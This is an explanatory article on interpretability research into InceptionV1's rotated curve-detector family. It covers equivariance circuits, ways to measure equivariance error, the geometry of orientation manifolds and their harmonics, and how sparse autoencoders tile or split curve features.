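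The rule for responses can be derived from the rule for weights. When the image turns, the pre-activation of *T*(*b*) is the sum, over all inputs *a*, of *W*(*T*(*a*) → *T*(*b*)) times the activation of *T*(*a*). By the rule for weights, each of those weights equals *W*(*a* → *b*). If the earlier layer is already equivariant, the activation of *T*(*a*) on the turned image equals that of *a* on the original. The sum therefore equals the pre-activation of *b* on the original image. Every neuron uses the same ReLU, so the activations are also equal, provided that *b* and *T*(*b*) have the same constant.

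*Curve Circuits* studies the full curve circuit, whose neurons are less regular than these eight. A turn of 36 degrees is also harder to handle than a quarter-turn, because it doesn't map a 5 × 5 grid of weights onto itself.

### Circuits that create, remove and preserve equivariance

The calculation assumes that the earlier layer is already equivariant, so something else must produce equivariance in the first place. Olah and colleagues found circuits that build a rotating family from inputs with no orientation. Their example is a family of fifteen neurons in 3a, which *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes in detail. These neurons respond to fine texture on one side and coarse or blurred texture on the other, such as the latticework of a microphone against an out-of-focus background. Each responds most strongly to a limited range of directions for this change, and together they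 cover all 360 degrees.

The weights suggest that high-low frequency detectors get their orientation from the spatial arrangement of their inputs, rather than from similar, weaker detectors in the layer before. The strongest inputs to every detector came from the same two groups of conv2d2 neurons, one responding to fine textures and the other to coarse. When the researchers drew textures at various angles, each group's combined response depended on how fine the texture was and hardly at all on its angle. A detector is excited by the fine-texture group on one side and the coarse-texture group on the other, and inhibited where the textures are reversed. Rotating this arrangement of weights produces another member of the family.

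Neuron 181 in conv2d2, one of the inputs, already detects a contrast between two textures. If a detector in 3a relied on that contrast signal, the weights from neuron 181 should have formed a positive stripe down the middle of the grid, where the boundary falls. Instead, they followed the pattern of the fine-texture group.

A circle detector does the reverse and removes orientation. One might take input from four curve detectors, one at each quarter of a ring, all with a weight of 2. A ring with its right-hand quarter missing might give responses of 10 at the top, 0 on the right, 10 at the bottom and 10 on the left, for a weighted total of 60. After a quarter-turn clockwise, the zero is at the bottom, but the total is still 60 because each response has moved to a different neuron at a different place and is multiplied by the same weight. Olah and colleagues found this construction at more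 than one scale. Small curve detectors in conv2d2 feed a small circle detector in 3a, and large ones in 3b feed a large circle detector in 4a.

In the team's colour examples, the weights that create equivariance have the same pattern as the weights that remove it, with inputs and outputs exchanged. Some circuits create equivariance and then immediately remove it. For example, general colour detectors and general black-and-white detectors combine into detectors for colour on one side and black and white on the other, at various orientations. Those then combine into detectors for a black-and-white centre surrounded by colour, for which orientation no longer matters.

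The connection from early curves to later curves preserves equivariance, because both layers have oriented neurons and the weight between two neurons depends on the angle between their orientations. A circuit can preserve one symmetry while removing another. When colour-contrast detectors feed line detectors, the result still rotates with the image but no longer changes with hue. A whole layer can't simply be labelled equivariant or not, since 3b contains families of rotated detectors alongside neurons that respond to textures at any angle.

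### Learned copies and built-in copies

InceptionV1's design guarantees shifted copies of every feature but not rotated ones. Training produced each rotated curve detector as a separate neuron, with no link to the others.

A network without convolution also has to learn shifted copies of a feature separately. Trained on images, it learns Gabor filters over and over at different positions, orientations and sizes. Convolution makes the copies at different positions automatically, which lets networks learn far more from the same data. Group convolutions extend this to rotation by forcing weights to obey *W*(*a* → *b*) = *W*(*T*(*a*) → *T*(*b*)) for every transformation *T* in a chosen set. The network then learns one template, and its architecture generates the rest of the family.

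Olah and colleagues trained such a network, loosely based on InceptionV1, on ImageNet. They forced half of its neurons to come in families of 16 rotated copies, 22.5 degrees apart, and the other half to be invariant to rotation. They put no effort into tuning the network and called its test accuracy "abysmal". But in the layer corresponding to 3b, it learned counterparts of several large families in InceptionV1: curve detectors, boundary detectors, detectors for sharp curves that stick out, and detectors for fur parting in a particular direction.

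The team counted this as a successful prediction because the result could have contradicted its account of InceptionV1. Researchers who sort neurons into families by eye may be imposing an order of their own. A network that has to learn in families should find many of the same ones if they are real, but would have no particular reason to if they were a product of selective looking.

Only the choice of templates counts as evidence here, because a network with forced rotations will contain rotated copies of whatever it learns. A curve template is a fairly safe guess for any network trained on photographs, but the templates for parting fur are more surprising. The team judged the match by comparing optimized images, and doesn't describe listing the expected families before training. The poor accuracy is another reason for caution, since a better-trained network might have kept different templates.

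That accuracy is weak evidence about built-in equivariance in general. *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning* (2026), a tutorial, cites earlier work that found such networks hard to optimize without careful tuning, and this one wasn't carefully tuned. According to the tutorial, built-in symmetry can help networks use data better in some settings, while in others researchers have relaxed or dropped it. Rotation is also a questionable symmetry for the later layers of an image classifier. Photographs show many dogs facing left or right but few upside down, and in the middle layers of InceptionV1, rotated copies become less common while mirrored pairs, such as detectors for left-facing and right-facing dog snouts, become more common.

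In *Structure is in the zoom*, Amin (2026) compares plain networks with ones that have rotation equivariance built in, on a much smaller task. Both kinds used the same three-layer design to classify handwritten digits rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. The built-in version applied its layers to all four rotations of each image, which made its activations exactly equivariant, and then averaged over the four rotations, which made the result invariant.

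Amin's measure is based on the number of dimensions over which a layer's activations spread, which grows as one adds images. If this number grows faster when one adds the images one rotation at a time than when one adds them in random order, the activations must differ between rotations. The measure is the difference between the two growth rates, and it is zero when the activations do not depend on rotation.

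In the second layer, the difference was 0.092 for the plain network and 0.093 for the built-in network before averaging. After averaging, it was zero. In the third layer, the differences were 0.068 and 0.096, but they varied by 0.05 to 0.06 between training runs, so the gap between them means little. All versions still distinguished the digits.

So the plain network kept about as much information about rotation as the one with built-in symmetry. This doesn't show that it stored the information in the same way, because activations can differ between rotations without being reordered copies of each other. The digits are also more relevant to lines than to curves, because a family of curve detectors has to distinguish orientations a half-turn apart, and a pen stroke looks much the same in both. Amin could attribute some of the variation to the average effect of rotation, and because of this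 similarity, between 97% and 99% of that portion repeated every half-turn.

### Why the equation can't hold exactly

Even a perfectly trained network would have trouble satisfying the equation for ten rotations, because pixels form a square grid. Rotating an image by a multiple of 90 degrees moves every pixel exactly onto a grid position. At other angles, a program has to estimate each new value from several old ones. Schlesinger and colleagues explain that these rotations blur the image slightly and lose its corners. Of the nine turns by 36, 72, 108 degrees and so on, only the half-turn is a multiple of 90 degrees, so the other eight damage the image before the network sees it.

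The network's own maps and filters are also square grids, and much coarser ones. This could matter a lot, since the thin streaks in the heatmaps of drawn curves show that the ten responses can change sharply after a barely visible rotation. Responses that do this can't be exact copies of each other, however well the preferred orientations line up.

The training images are another source of unevenness. Some orientations are more common than others because photographs contain horizons, walls and tree trunks, and cups and bowls mostly appear the right way up. A network gains little from representing rare orientations as accurately as common ones. *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (2026) notes that training encourages a network to be only approximately equivariant, and only on images like those it was trained on. In its experiments, small networks trained to respect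 left-right mirroring were always more equivariant to that than to up-down mirroring, though some were somewhat equivariant to up-down mirroring without being trained for it.

The evidence is mixed on whether the gaps in the curve family arise because some curve orientations are rarer in the training images. Bruintjes, Motyka and van Gemert (2023), in *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?*, trained a small network on upright digits and again on digits turned by random quarter-turns. They left out 0, 1, 6 and 8, which can look alike when turned. The early layers learned about the same amount of rotation equivariance from both sets. Even upright handwriting contains strokes at many angles, so this result doesn't settle the question for photographs. Counting how often curves of each orientation occur in ImageNet would be a more direct test. If curves were just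 as common in the gaps as elsewhere, chance during training would be a better explanation.

The hand-picked examples look more regular than the network does. Olah and colleagues warn that one member of a family may be wired slightly differently or have a small exception. Someone who studies a single member and assumes the rest are the same could miss such a difference.

### Has anyone measured the error?

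Nobody appears to have published an equivariance error for the curve detectors. The Circuits articles show tuning curves and weight grids but do not quantify their phrase "at least approximately". The error should be easy to calculate, because the radial tuning curve for 3b already requires measuring every detector's response to arcs drawn at every orientation. Drawing a new arc at each angle would also avoid the blur from rotating a finished image. The result would need a baseline, such as the error after randomly reordering the ten neurons.

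Bruintjes and colleagues come closest. Inspired by the work of Olah and colleagues, they set out to replace its manual inspection with an automatic score. For each neuron, they rotate the image and record the neuron's new activation map. They then look for the neuron whose map of the original image, rotated by the same amount, correlates best with that new map. If a neuron for arch-shaped curves has a rotated copy for curves shaped like a closing bracket, the copy should give a correlation close to 1. They tested six networks trained on ImageNet, including Inception-V3, a successor of InceptionV1, on 2,000 photographs each.

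Early layers scored higher for equivariance than for invariance, so a rotated feature was more likely to reappear in a different neuron than in the same one. This supports the general claim that networks learn rotated copies of features. Inception-V3 was among the most equivariant of the six networks in its early, middle and late layers, but among the least equivariant in its final output. Across the networks, rotation equivariance before the final stage was only weakly related to accuracy.

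The score is a limited test of the curve family because it averages over all the neurons in a layer. Picking the best match from hundreds of candidates will also raise it somewhat by chance. Because of the pixel grid, the score handles only multiples of 90 degrees. In an ideal family of ten, a quarter-turn moves an arc from one detector's preferred orientation to midway between two others, 18 degrees from each. The best match would therefore be imperfect even if the family were perfectly equivariant to its own ten rotations.

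Another approach is to learn the transformation that takes a network's activations for an image to those for its rotated copy, rather than specifying how the neurons should change places. *Equivariant Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) did this on a dataset of simple shapes. The learned transformation explained more than 97% of the change that quarter-turns caused in the activations, for three kinds of network. This shows that activations change predictably under rotation, but not that individual neurons are copies of one another, because the learned transformation can mix them freely.

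Schlesinger and colleagues use a method that doesn't require fitting a transformation. They compute how similar the activations are for each pair of images, repeat this after turning all the images, and compare the two tables of similarities with a score called centred kernel alignment. In an exactly equivariant curve family, turning the images would only reorder the neurons' activations, which leaves every similarity unchanged, so the family would score 1. A lower score rules out exact equivariance of this kind, but a score of 1 doesn't prove it.

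This would suit the real curve detectors, whose uneven spacing makes it unclear which neuron should take over from which. It can also separate errors in the network from damage to the image. Applied to raw pixels, the score fell short of 1 by only about 0.0001 at angles that needed estimated pixel values, whereas for the networks tested the shortfall reached between 0.04 and 0.51. But the score barely changes when fine detail is lost. At the same angles, a direct measure of error was hundreds of times larger or more, so a thorough test of the curve family would report both measures.

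### Finding families automatically

An error measure can be applied only after the neurons have been grouped into families, and Olah and colleagues did this by going through neurons one at a time. Gorton (2024), in *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*, automated the grouping for 3b. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that describes several sets of activations at once, usually from different layers or networks. Gorton instead used activations from transformed versions of the same photograph, with 16 rotations spaced 22.5 degrees apart, each with and without a mirror flip.

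For each photograph, the program picks ten positions, with a bias towards strong activations, and tracks each one as the image turns or flips. The crosscoder receives only the 480 activations from the untransformed image and has to predict the activations at the same point in all 32 versions, using as few features as possible. Each feature therefore has 32 blocks of 480 numbers, one for each version, which give the feature's contribution to the layer's activations in that version.

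A feature for arches and a feature for closing brackets have the same blocks in a different order, because an arch turned by 90 degrees is a closing bracket. To compare two features, Gorton rearranges the blocks of one in all 32 permitted ways and keeps the highest similarity:

*S*(*i*, *j*) = max over *g* of cos(*f*ᵢ, *g* · *f*ⱼ)

where *f*ᵢ and *f*ⱼ are the two features' full sets of numbers. Members of one family score highly however far apart their orientations are. When Gorton plotted the features so that similar ones lay close together, they formed distinct clusters that largely matched the families researchers had already proposed for the layer.

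An ordinary sparse autoencoder trained on 3b gave much less distinct clusters. The comparison favours the crosscoder, though, because the plot for the ordinary autoencoder measured similarity without trying any rotations, so detectors for arches and bowls would look unrelated even if they were perfect rotated copies. Gorton had earlier worked on a fairer method, which records how an ordinary autoencoder's features respond to all the transformed images and then rearranges those records. The paper describes this method but gives no results for it.

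The blocks within one feature also show its symmetry. In curve features, blocks resembled each other only after a full 360-degree turn, while in line features they also matched after 180 degrees. The crosscoder thus learned the difference between curves and lines from photographs alone.

Gorton still chose the set of rotations, and high similarity between blocks isn't the same as a low equivariance error. But training a group crosscoder involves a quantity close to the missing measurement, which is the error in predicting the activations for the transformed images from those for the original photograph. If 3b were exactly equivariant to the 32 transformations, the original's activations would determine all the others, and any prediction error would come from the crosscoder's own limits. Gorton doesn't report this error for each rotation separately. If it were much larger at 22.5 degrees than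 at 90, the pixel grid would be a likely cause, while a large error at 90 degrees would suggest that the network itself was the cause.

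## When does a family of tuned neurons form a circle in activation space?

Gorton's crosscoder takes in the activations at one position of an image as a list of numbers. Such a list also gives the coordinates of a point. The ten curve detectors supply ten coordinates, so each image corresponds to a point in a ten-dimensional activation space. An image that activates none of the detectors corresponds to the origin, where every coordinate is zero.

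As an arc turns, the ten responses change and the point

**r**(θ) = (*r*₁(θ), *r*₂(θ), …, *r*₁₀(θ))

moves. The path that it traces while θ runs from 0 to 360 degrees is the orientation manifold. The same definition works for all 480 neurons of 3b, and the ten-dimensional path is then a kind of shadow of the 480-dimensional one.

In mathematics, a one-dimensional manifold looks like a piece of a line from close up. A circle is one, but a figure of eight isn't, because it crosses itself. Researchers who study neural networks use the word more loosely. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) use it for curved, low-dimensional structures that activations appear to lie on. They admit that this usage is partly convention and "partly hope", and they adopt the strict definition as a working assumption.

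### Why a closed path is weak evidence

After a full turn, a drawn arc has the same pixels as at the start, so the network produces the same activations and the path ends where it began. The path also has no jumps, because every operation in the network, such as adding, multiplying or applying a ReLU, is continuous, so a small enough change in its input makes only a small change in its output.

As an arc rotates through a full turn, the activations of any group of neurons in the network trace a closed path. This is true even of ten dog detectors or ten neurons with random weights. The path may be an irregular loop, a line traced out and back, or a single point if none of the neurons responds to arcs.

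The loop therefore comes from the stimulus. *Evaluating State Space Discovery by Persistent Cohomology in the Spatial Representation System* distinguishes structure that comes from a periodic input, such as the orientation of a visual stimulus, from structure that a network of brain cells generates on its own. Some head-direction circuits maintain a ring of activity without sensory input. InceptionV1 can't do this, because each image passes through it once and no activity carries over to the next.

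In *The geometry of cognition*, Bayones, Narain and Rossi-Pool (2026) reserve the word "manifold" for structure that meets stricter criteria: it should reappear across sessions, animals or splits of the data, have a shape that a flat subspace doesn't capture, and constrain the population's activity. One can turn these criteria into four conditions for curve detectors. A family of neurons could fail any of the four and still trace a closed path.

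### Different orientations give different points

If the path passes through the same point at two orientations, later layers can't use these neurons alone to distinguish them. For example, if ten neurons respond equally to an arc and to its half-turned copy, their path returns to its start after 180 degrees and then repeats. The path can still be a perfect circle, but each point on it represents two orientations.

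*Topological structure of population activity in mouse visual cortex* (Beshkov, Fyhn and colleagues, 2024) reports such a circle in the activity of a group of cells with strong orientation preferences, recorded while mice watched images at many rotations. A family of neurons can also partly fail to form a circle. In one mouse recording that Amin analysed, the average responses to striped patterns drifting in opposite directions had a correlation of 0.59, compared with 0.14 for patterns drifting at right angles to each other. The path through these responses bends back towards itself without quite meeting. The echoes in layer 3a should have a similar effect.

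Layer 3b has no echoes, but its ring of curve detectors has two large gaps at the top. If all ten neurons are silent in both gaps, the path is at the origin in both and forms a figure of eight, so an arc in one gap produces the same point as an arc in the other. This might well happen with flat curves. Other neurons in the layer, such as the double curve detectors, could still distinguish the two gaps.

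### Nearby orientations give nearby points

If activations change without jumps as a curve rotates, a small enough rotation will change them only slightly, but it may have to be very small. For example, ten neurons might each fire for a dozen narrow bands of orientation, scattered at random around the circle. Every orientation could still produce its own combination of responses, so the activations would trace a closed path that never meets itself. Any such path is a circle in topology, which ignores stretching and bending. But arcs at 10 and 12 degrees might be as far apart in activation space as arcs at 10 and 190 degrees, and a slight disturbance of the activations could then change the apparent orientation completely.

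The thin streaks in the heatmaps of drawn curves are a mild case of this. One could measure how bad it is by plotting the distance between two points against the angle between their arcs. With narrow tuning, the distance should rise smoothly and then level off, because no neuron responds to both arcs once the angle between them is large enough.

### The path keeps its shape for other curves

A circle that exists only for thin black arcs of one radius would be little evidence about curves in general. Suppose five neurons responded only to light curves on dark backgrounds and the other five only to dark curves on light ones. The activations of each group could form a good circle, but the two circles would lie in different dimensions, and a later layer that had learned to compute orientation from one group would get no information about orientation from the other.

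Scaling all ten responses equally does less harm, because it changes the path's size but not its shape. Together, the paths for all strengths form a cone with its tip at the origin.

The path's shape varies somewhat with the curve's radius, because a curve detector tolerates more rotation in a tight curve than in a flat one. The shape must change completely as the curve flattens into a thin straight line, because the line looks the same after half a turn and so traces its path twice in a full turn. Radius and orientation together therefore form a Möbius strip, the surface made by joining the ends of a ribbon after a half-twist. The tightest arcs lie along its single edge, which takes a full turn of the arc to trace, and straight lines lie along its middle, which takes half a turn. In any network, the path can keep its shape only over a limited range of radii.

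### Photographs land near the path

Rotating a drawn arc through 360 degrees traces a single path in activation space, but photographs might produce activations off that path. For example, the top and bottom edges of a lemon curve in opposite directions, and if both fall within the receptive field, they can excite opposite detectors at the same time. If the responses added, the resulting point would be about as far from the path as the path is from the origin.

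Bhalla and colleagues use a model that allows for this. It treats an activation as a sum of a few points, each from its own manifold, so only the part that a given curve contributes has to lie on the orientation manifold. They present the model as a useful abstraction and don't claim that networks obey it. The model makes the condition more reasonable but harder to test, because a test must first separate the contributions, and the method of separation could impose a shape on them.

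### The ideal family and its harmonics

An ideal family shows what shape to expect. Let *N* neurons share one tuning curve *g*, with preferred orientations α₁, α₂ and so on spaced evenly around the circle:

*r*ₙ(θ) = *g*(θ − αₙ)

The covariance of two neurons measures how far their responses rise and fall together as the arc turns. If all orientations occur equally often, it depends only on the angle between the two preferred orientations. For four neurons the table of covariances is

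```
  c0  c1  c2  c1
  c1  c0  c1  c2
  c2  c1  c0  c1
  c1  c2  c1  c0
```

Each row is the row above moved one place to the right. Mathematicians call such a matrix circulant.

Principal components are the perpendicular directions in activation space along which the points spread out most, and they are the patterns that the covariance matrix stretches without changing. For a circulant matrix these patterns are waves. If neuron *n* has the weight cos(ωαₙ), where ω is a whole number, multiplying by the matrix gives

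Σₙ *c*(αₘ − αₙ) cos(ωαₙ) = λ cos(ωαₘ), with λ = Σₖ *c*(αₖ) cos(ωαₖ)

Multiplying the pattern cos(ωαₙ) by the covariance matrix gives the same pattern scaled by λ, the variance along it. The sine terms cancel because the covariance between two neurons is the same whether the angle from one to the other is clockwise or anticlockwise. The pattern sin(ωαₙ) has the same λ, so the principal components come in pairs. Ten neurons have four such pairs and two unpaired components. In one of these, the sign alternates from neuron to neuron. In the other, all ten neurons rise and fall together, and there is almost no variance along it.

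Each pair spans a plane, and in that plane the point goes around a circle ω times per turn of the arc. This is the harmonic ω. De and Chaudhuri (2023) derive this for populations of brain cells in *Common population codes produce extremely nonlinear neural manifolds*. A simulation in *"What" x "When" working memory representations using Laplace Neural Manifolds* (2024) agrees with the derivation. It used bell-shaped tuning curves around a ring, and the two components that explained the most variance were wave-shaped.

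How the variance divides among the harmonics depends on *g*. For a Gaussian bump with a standard deviation of σ radians, the variance in harmonic ω is proportional to

exp(−σ²ω²)

A standard deviation of 36 degrees is 0.628 radians, so σ² is 0.395. The first four harmonics then contribute 0.674, 0.206, 0.029 and 0.002, which sum to 0.911. The first three make up about 74%, 23% and 3% of that total. This calculation is idealized, since the real detectors' bumps are neither identical nor evenly spaced.

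The width of the bump matters a great deal:

| Standard deviation of the bump | ω = 1 | ω = 2 | ω = 3 | ω = 4 and above | Dimensions needed for 95% of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20° | 43% | 30% | 16% | 10% | 8 |
| 36° | 74% | 23% | 3% | under 1% | 4 |
| 60° | 96% | 4% | under 1% | under 1% | 2 |

De and Chaudhuri show that the number of dimensions grows roughly as 1/σ, so halving the width about doubles it.

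### How a circle fills more than two dimensions

The path has an intrinsic dimension of one because a single number, the orientation of the arc, fixes a point's position on it. Its linear dimension, the number of perpendicular directions needed to contain it, can be much larger because the path isn't flat. For example, the rim of a saddle-shaped potato crisp is a closed loop that needs three dimensions and rises and falls twice per circuit, as a second harmonic does. *Classification and Geometry of General Perceptual Manifolds* (2017) models ring-shaped responses as closed curves with one or more harmonics on the surface of a sphere, and the flat circle is the simplest case.

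The path traced by narrowly tuned neurons cannot lie in a plane. Any weighted sum of cos θ and sin θ is another cosine, positive over half of the circle, so neurons that trace a flat circle must be very broadly tuned. The ReLU can narrow this tuning. If a neuron's pre-activation is a plain cosine, the ReLU removes the negative half, leaving a response with about 84% of its variance in the first harmonic and 15% in the second. The ReLU therefore bends the flat circle formed by the pre-activations of a family of such neurons.

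So a second or third harmonic in the responses doesn't by itself show that the network represents anything about the arc beyond its orientation. This is relevant to the harmonics Fel and colleagues measured in InceptionV1.

The split between odd and even harmonics is more informative, because only the odd ones distinguish an arch from a bowl. Rotating the curve by half a turn flips the sign of the odd harmonics and leaves the even ones unchanged. In the example with a 36-degree bump, the odd harmonics hold 77% of the variance. If each neuron also responded to the opposite orientation, a fifth as strongly as to its preferred one, that share would fall to 60%. If the two responses were equally strong, the share would be zero, and the path would go around twice for each full turn of the curve.

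Dropping the small harmonics can produce misleading ripples, or ringing. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) describes this effect in its study of how a language model tracks a character count. In the 36-degree example, the first two harmonics hold 97% of the variance, but rebuilding a bump of height 100 from its average and those two harmonics gives a peak of 89, a dip to −7 at 117 degrees and a rise to +7 at 180 degrees. A researcher who looked only at the reduced data might mistake the rise at 180 degrees for an echo.

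### What uneven spacing does

When the neurons are unevenly spaced, the covariance matrix is no longer circulant. The two components of a pair get different variances, which squashes their circle, and each component can mix several harmonics. De and Chaudhuri find that the ideal variances remain a good approximation. For randomly placed neurons, the approximation improves quickly as their number grows, but a family of ten is small.

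Missing detectors change the shape most. In an ideal family of ten with a peak response of 100 and 20-degree bumps, the path stays between 94 and 104 units from the origin. If one detector is missing, the path comes within 28 units of the origin in the middle of the gap, and if two adjacent detectors are missing, it comes within about 4, close to the pinch that makes a figure of eight.

One could measure how far a family departs from the ideal by comparing how much variance its harmonics capture with how much the same number of principal components capture, since principal components capture the most variance possible for a given number of dimensions. On the character-count curve in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, harmonics captured at most 10% less variance than principal components.

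### Looking for the hole

Persistent homology finds holes in a cloud of points. A program puts a small ball around each point and grows them all at the same rate. If the points lie around a loop, neighbouring balls first join into a ring and later fill the hole in the middle. A hole's persistence is the range of ball sizes over which it exists. If one hole lasts much longer than any other, the points probably lie around a loop.

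Noise in many dimensions can hide the loop. In *Persistent Homology for High-dimensional Data Based on Spectral Methods*, Damrich, Berens and Kobak (2023) put points on a circle of radius 1 in 50 dimensions and added noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 to every coordinate. The noise alone separates two points by about 2.5 units, more than the circle's diameter, so all the distances become similar and the true hole no longer stands out. In few dimensions, the problem is instead that stray points inside the circle fill the hole early. Photographs of faint curves would produce such points for the curve detectors, since weak responses lie near the tip of the cone. Keeping only strong activations would help, but the result could then depend on the threshold.

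The choice of distance also matters. In recordings of up to 50,000 cells, Beshkov and colleagues usually found more than three holes when they used straight-line distances. When they measured distance in short hops from neighbour to neighbour, they found a single circle for nearly every type of image, provided they had many cells and angles. Damrich and colleagues got poor results from that kind of distance, probably because one false link across the circle creates a shortcut. They recommend distances based on random walks between neighbours, which a single false link hardly affects.

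Whether the path goes around the circle once or twice cannot be determined from any of these distances. Showing only half of the orientations can distinguish the two cases, because a path that goes around twice closes after 180 degrees, while one that goes around once is still open. Beshkov and colleagues repeated their analysis with the angles limited in this way.

### Reading orientation back out

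Another test is to train a decoder, a simple program that estimates orientation from activations, on some orientations and measure its error on the rest. Low error shows that different orientations give different points. To test the other conditions, one would also leave some radii, colours and photographs out of the training.

The result depends heavily on which arcs one leaves out of training. If the decoder has seen arcs at 10 and 12 degrees, it can guess 11 even when the path is badly tangled. Leaving out a third of the circle is too harsh, because a detector in the middle of that range, with a 20-degree bump, never exceeds about 1% of its peak during training. The decoder can't learn to use that detector, so it may fail even if the ring is perfect. An average error can also hide large errors on some arcs. A decoder that is exact for 90% of arcs and half a turn wrong for the rest has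 an average error of only 18 degrees.

In the mouse recordings, Beshkov and colleagues could decode the angle more reliably from groups of cells whose activity formed a circle. But successful decoding shows only that the activity contains information about the angle, which can be true when the activity follows a path of almost any shape.

### Counting dimensions

Intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on a shape. A common way to estimate it is to count the neighbours within some distance of a point. Doubling that distance roughly doubles the count on a curve and quadruples it on a surface. An estimate near one would fit an orientation manifold, but would equally fit an open line or a circle that goes around twice.

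Counting principal components gives the linear dimension, which is far higher than the intrinsic dimension when tuning is narrow. Variation unrelated to the stimulus also raises estimates. *Exploring neural manifolds across a wide range of intrinsic dimensions* reports about 150 dimensions for visual responses to natural images, and no truly low-dimensional organization even for striped patterns. But Beshkov and colleagues found a circle for similar stimuli, and differences in method may explain some of the disagreement.

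Sampling can change the answer too. In one recording of 11,311 mouse cells, Amin found that the apparent dimension grew with an exponent of 0.25 when he added stimuli at random, 0.30 when he added directions in angular order and 0.35 when he added neighbouring cells. Drawn arcs avoid the noise in these recordings because InceptionV1 gives identical activations every time it sees the same drawing. Photographs cause a similar problem because everything else in the picture also moves the point in activation space.

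## Are the curve detectors separate features or readings of one manifold?

The ten curve detectors provide one set of coordinates for the path that activations trace as an arc rotates. Other directions in activation space can describe the same path, so the number of curve features 3b seems to contain depends on which directions one uses. Researchers have tried describing the family with a longer list of directions instead of the neurons, and more recently with a single subspace.

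### How a sparse autoencoder finds directions

A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation vector **x** as a weighted sum of directions from a learned list:

**x** ≈ **b** + *f*₁**d**₁ + *f*₂**d**₂ + …

Here **b** is a constant vector and each **d** is a direction of length 1. Each *f* is the strength of that direction in the current image. The autoencoder computes it much as the network computes a neuron, with a weighted sum and a ReLU. Training adjusts the directions and the weights to reduce a loss:

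loss = |**x** − reconstruction|² + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + …)

The first term penalizes errors, and the second penalizes the total strength of the *f*'s, so most of them are zero for any one image. A larger λ makes the description sparser. Because the list has more entries than there are neurons, the autoencoder can give separate directions to features that are in superposition. Researchers also call the learned directions features, although showing that the network uses them takes further evidence.

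Gorton trained her autoencoder on about five billion activations from the 96 neurons in the 5 × 5 branch of 3b. The autoencoder had eight directions per neuron, or 768 in all. As in her crosscoder work, she sampled ten positions from each photograph and favoured strong activations, because most positions show backgrounds and similar areas that produce little activity.

### Curves in the gaps

Gorton then tested the features with drawn curves, as the Circuits team had tested the neurons. Some features responded much like the known curve neurons. Others responded to orientations at which no neuron responds strongly, filling several of the gaps in the radial plot.

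This changes the family claim, which *Curve Detectors* makes only for the ten neurons. Gorton's features suggest that the branch as a whole covers the orientation circle better than those ten do, since a later layer could detect a curve whose orientation falls in a gap by combining several neurons with suitable weights. The gaps would then result partly from looking at one neuron at a time.

Gorton presented her findings as examples. She thought they reflected a more general trend but did not try to show this systematically. Her plots include only a subset of the new curve features, and she did not measure how much of the circle remained uncovered.

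She had also assumed that the network would keep each feature within one branch. In a later version of the paper, she trained an autoencoder on all 480 neurons of 3b and found that many features spread across branches. Curve features were among the most concentrated in the 5 × 5 branch, but even the most concentrated feature had only about 80% of its positive weight there. The original autoencoder therefore covered only part of each curve feature and could have missed features that depend on several branches.

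### Splitting a double curve detector

Neuron 359 in 3b is one of the double curve detectors, and the Circuits team thought it was probably polysemantic. In Gorton's autoencoder, two of the three features with the most weight on this neuron were single-curve detectors, one for each orientation, and the third still responded to both.

Gorton suspected that the third feature was a failure of the autoencoder, so she trained two more autoencoders with larger sparsity penalties. As the penalty rose, the double feature's maximum activation fell and those of the two single-curve features rose.

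An invented example shows why this could happen. Suppose a left-facing curve activates neuron 359 and a second neuron, while a right-facing curve activates neuron 359 and a third neuron, and each activation is 1. An autoencoder could use three directions, one along each neuron, so every curve would need two features, one of them shared, with a total strength of 2. It could instead use one direction for each curve, pointing midway between that curve's two neurons, so each curve would need a single feature with a strength of √2, or about 1.41. Both solutions reconstruct the activations exactly, but a larger penalty favours the second, which has no double feature.

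Gorton's result is what we would expect if neuron 359 takes part in two separate curve features. But the penalty also favours that description for reasons unrelated to how the network uses the neuron. If the network keeps the two curves separate, neurons in 4a should combine neuron 359 with others so that they respond to one orientation and cancel the other. One could test this by checking their weights.

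The purity claim concerned the ten main curve detectors, so a polysemantic double curve detector doesn't refute it. The close match between some features and known neurons mildly supports the claim, since the autoencoder could have split those neurons too. However, Gorton made the comparison with drawn curves, which can't show whether the neurons also respond to something else.

Another of her examples suggests a better test. Neuron 376 in 3b responds to boundaries, especially those with fur on one side, and the autoencoder appeared to split it into detectors for general boundaries and fur boundaries. One could run the crops that made 3b:379 fire without a visible curve through the same autoencoder. If a feature for fur or another texture accounted for many of them, the neuron would be less pure than the Circuits team claimed. If curve features accounted for them, that would support the team's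 explanation that the labeller had missed faint curves.

### Why a circle breaks into many directions

The new curve features could be separate features that superposition had hidden. They could also be extra samples of a single continuous variable, because an autoencoder can reduce its loss by adding directions even when the data contain only one such variable.

Consider points on a flat circle of radius 1, with *N* directions spaced evenly around it. Any point can be reconstructed exactly from the two nearest directions, and the average total strength needed is

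(*N*/π) tan(π/*N*)

If only the nearest direction is allowed to be active, the reconstruction has an error instead. The table gives both quantities, with the error as a fraction of the point's squared distance from the centre.

| Directions | Average strength for exact reconstruction | Average error with one active direction |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.27 | 18% |
| 8 | 1.05 | 5% |
| 24 | 1.01 | 0.6% |

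Adding directions improves both figures, but by smaller and smaller amounts. If an autoencoder found 24 features in such data, that number would depend more on the autoencoder than on the circle.

In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained autoencoders on a circle of this kind. As they added directions, each one fired over a shorter stretch of the circle, and the loss kept falling slightly until there were dozens. They call this tiling. They worried that a large autoencoder might use most of its directions on a few common manifolds and miss rarer features. In one simulation, a single manifold whose loss fell very slowly took up so many directions that an autoencoder with 100 million directions discovered only 3 million features.

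In another experiment, the researchers varied each point's distance from the centre between 0.5 and 2, much as curves vary in strength from one photograph to another. The autoencoders then gained nothing from tiling with more than about two directions per dimension (one positive and one negative), or four for a flat circle. Michaud and colleagues thought this was probably the strongest argument that manifolds do not cause serious problems for autoencoders in practice.

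The autoencoder's fixed thresholds are a likely reason. With a threshold of cos 18°, or about 0.95, a direction fires only within 18 degrees of itself on a circle of radius 1. With the same threshold, it never fires at a strength of 0.9, and at a strength of 2 it fires for anything within 62 degrees. No single threshold gives the same narrow range of orientations at every strength.

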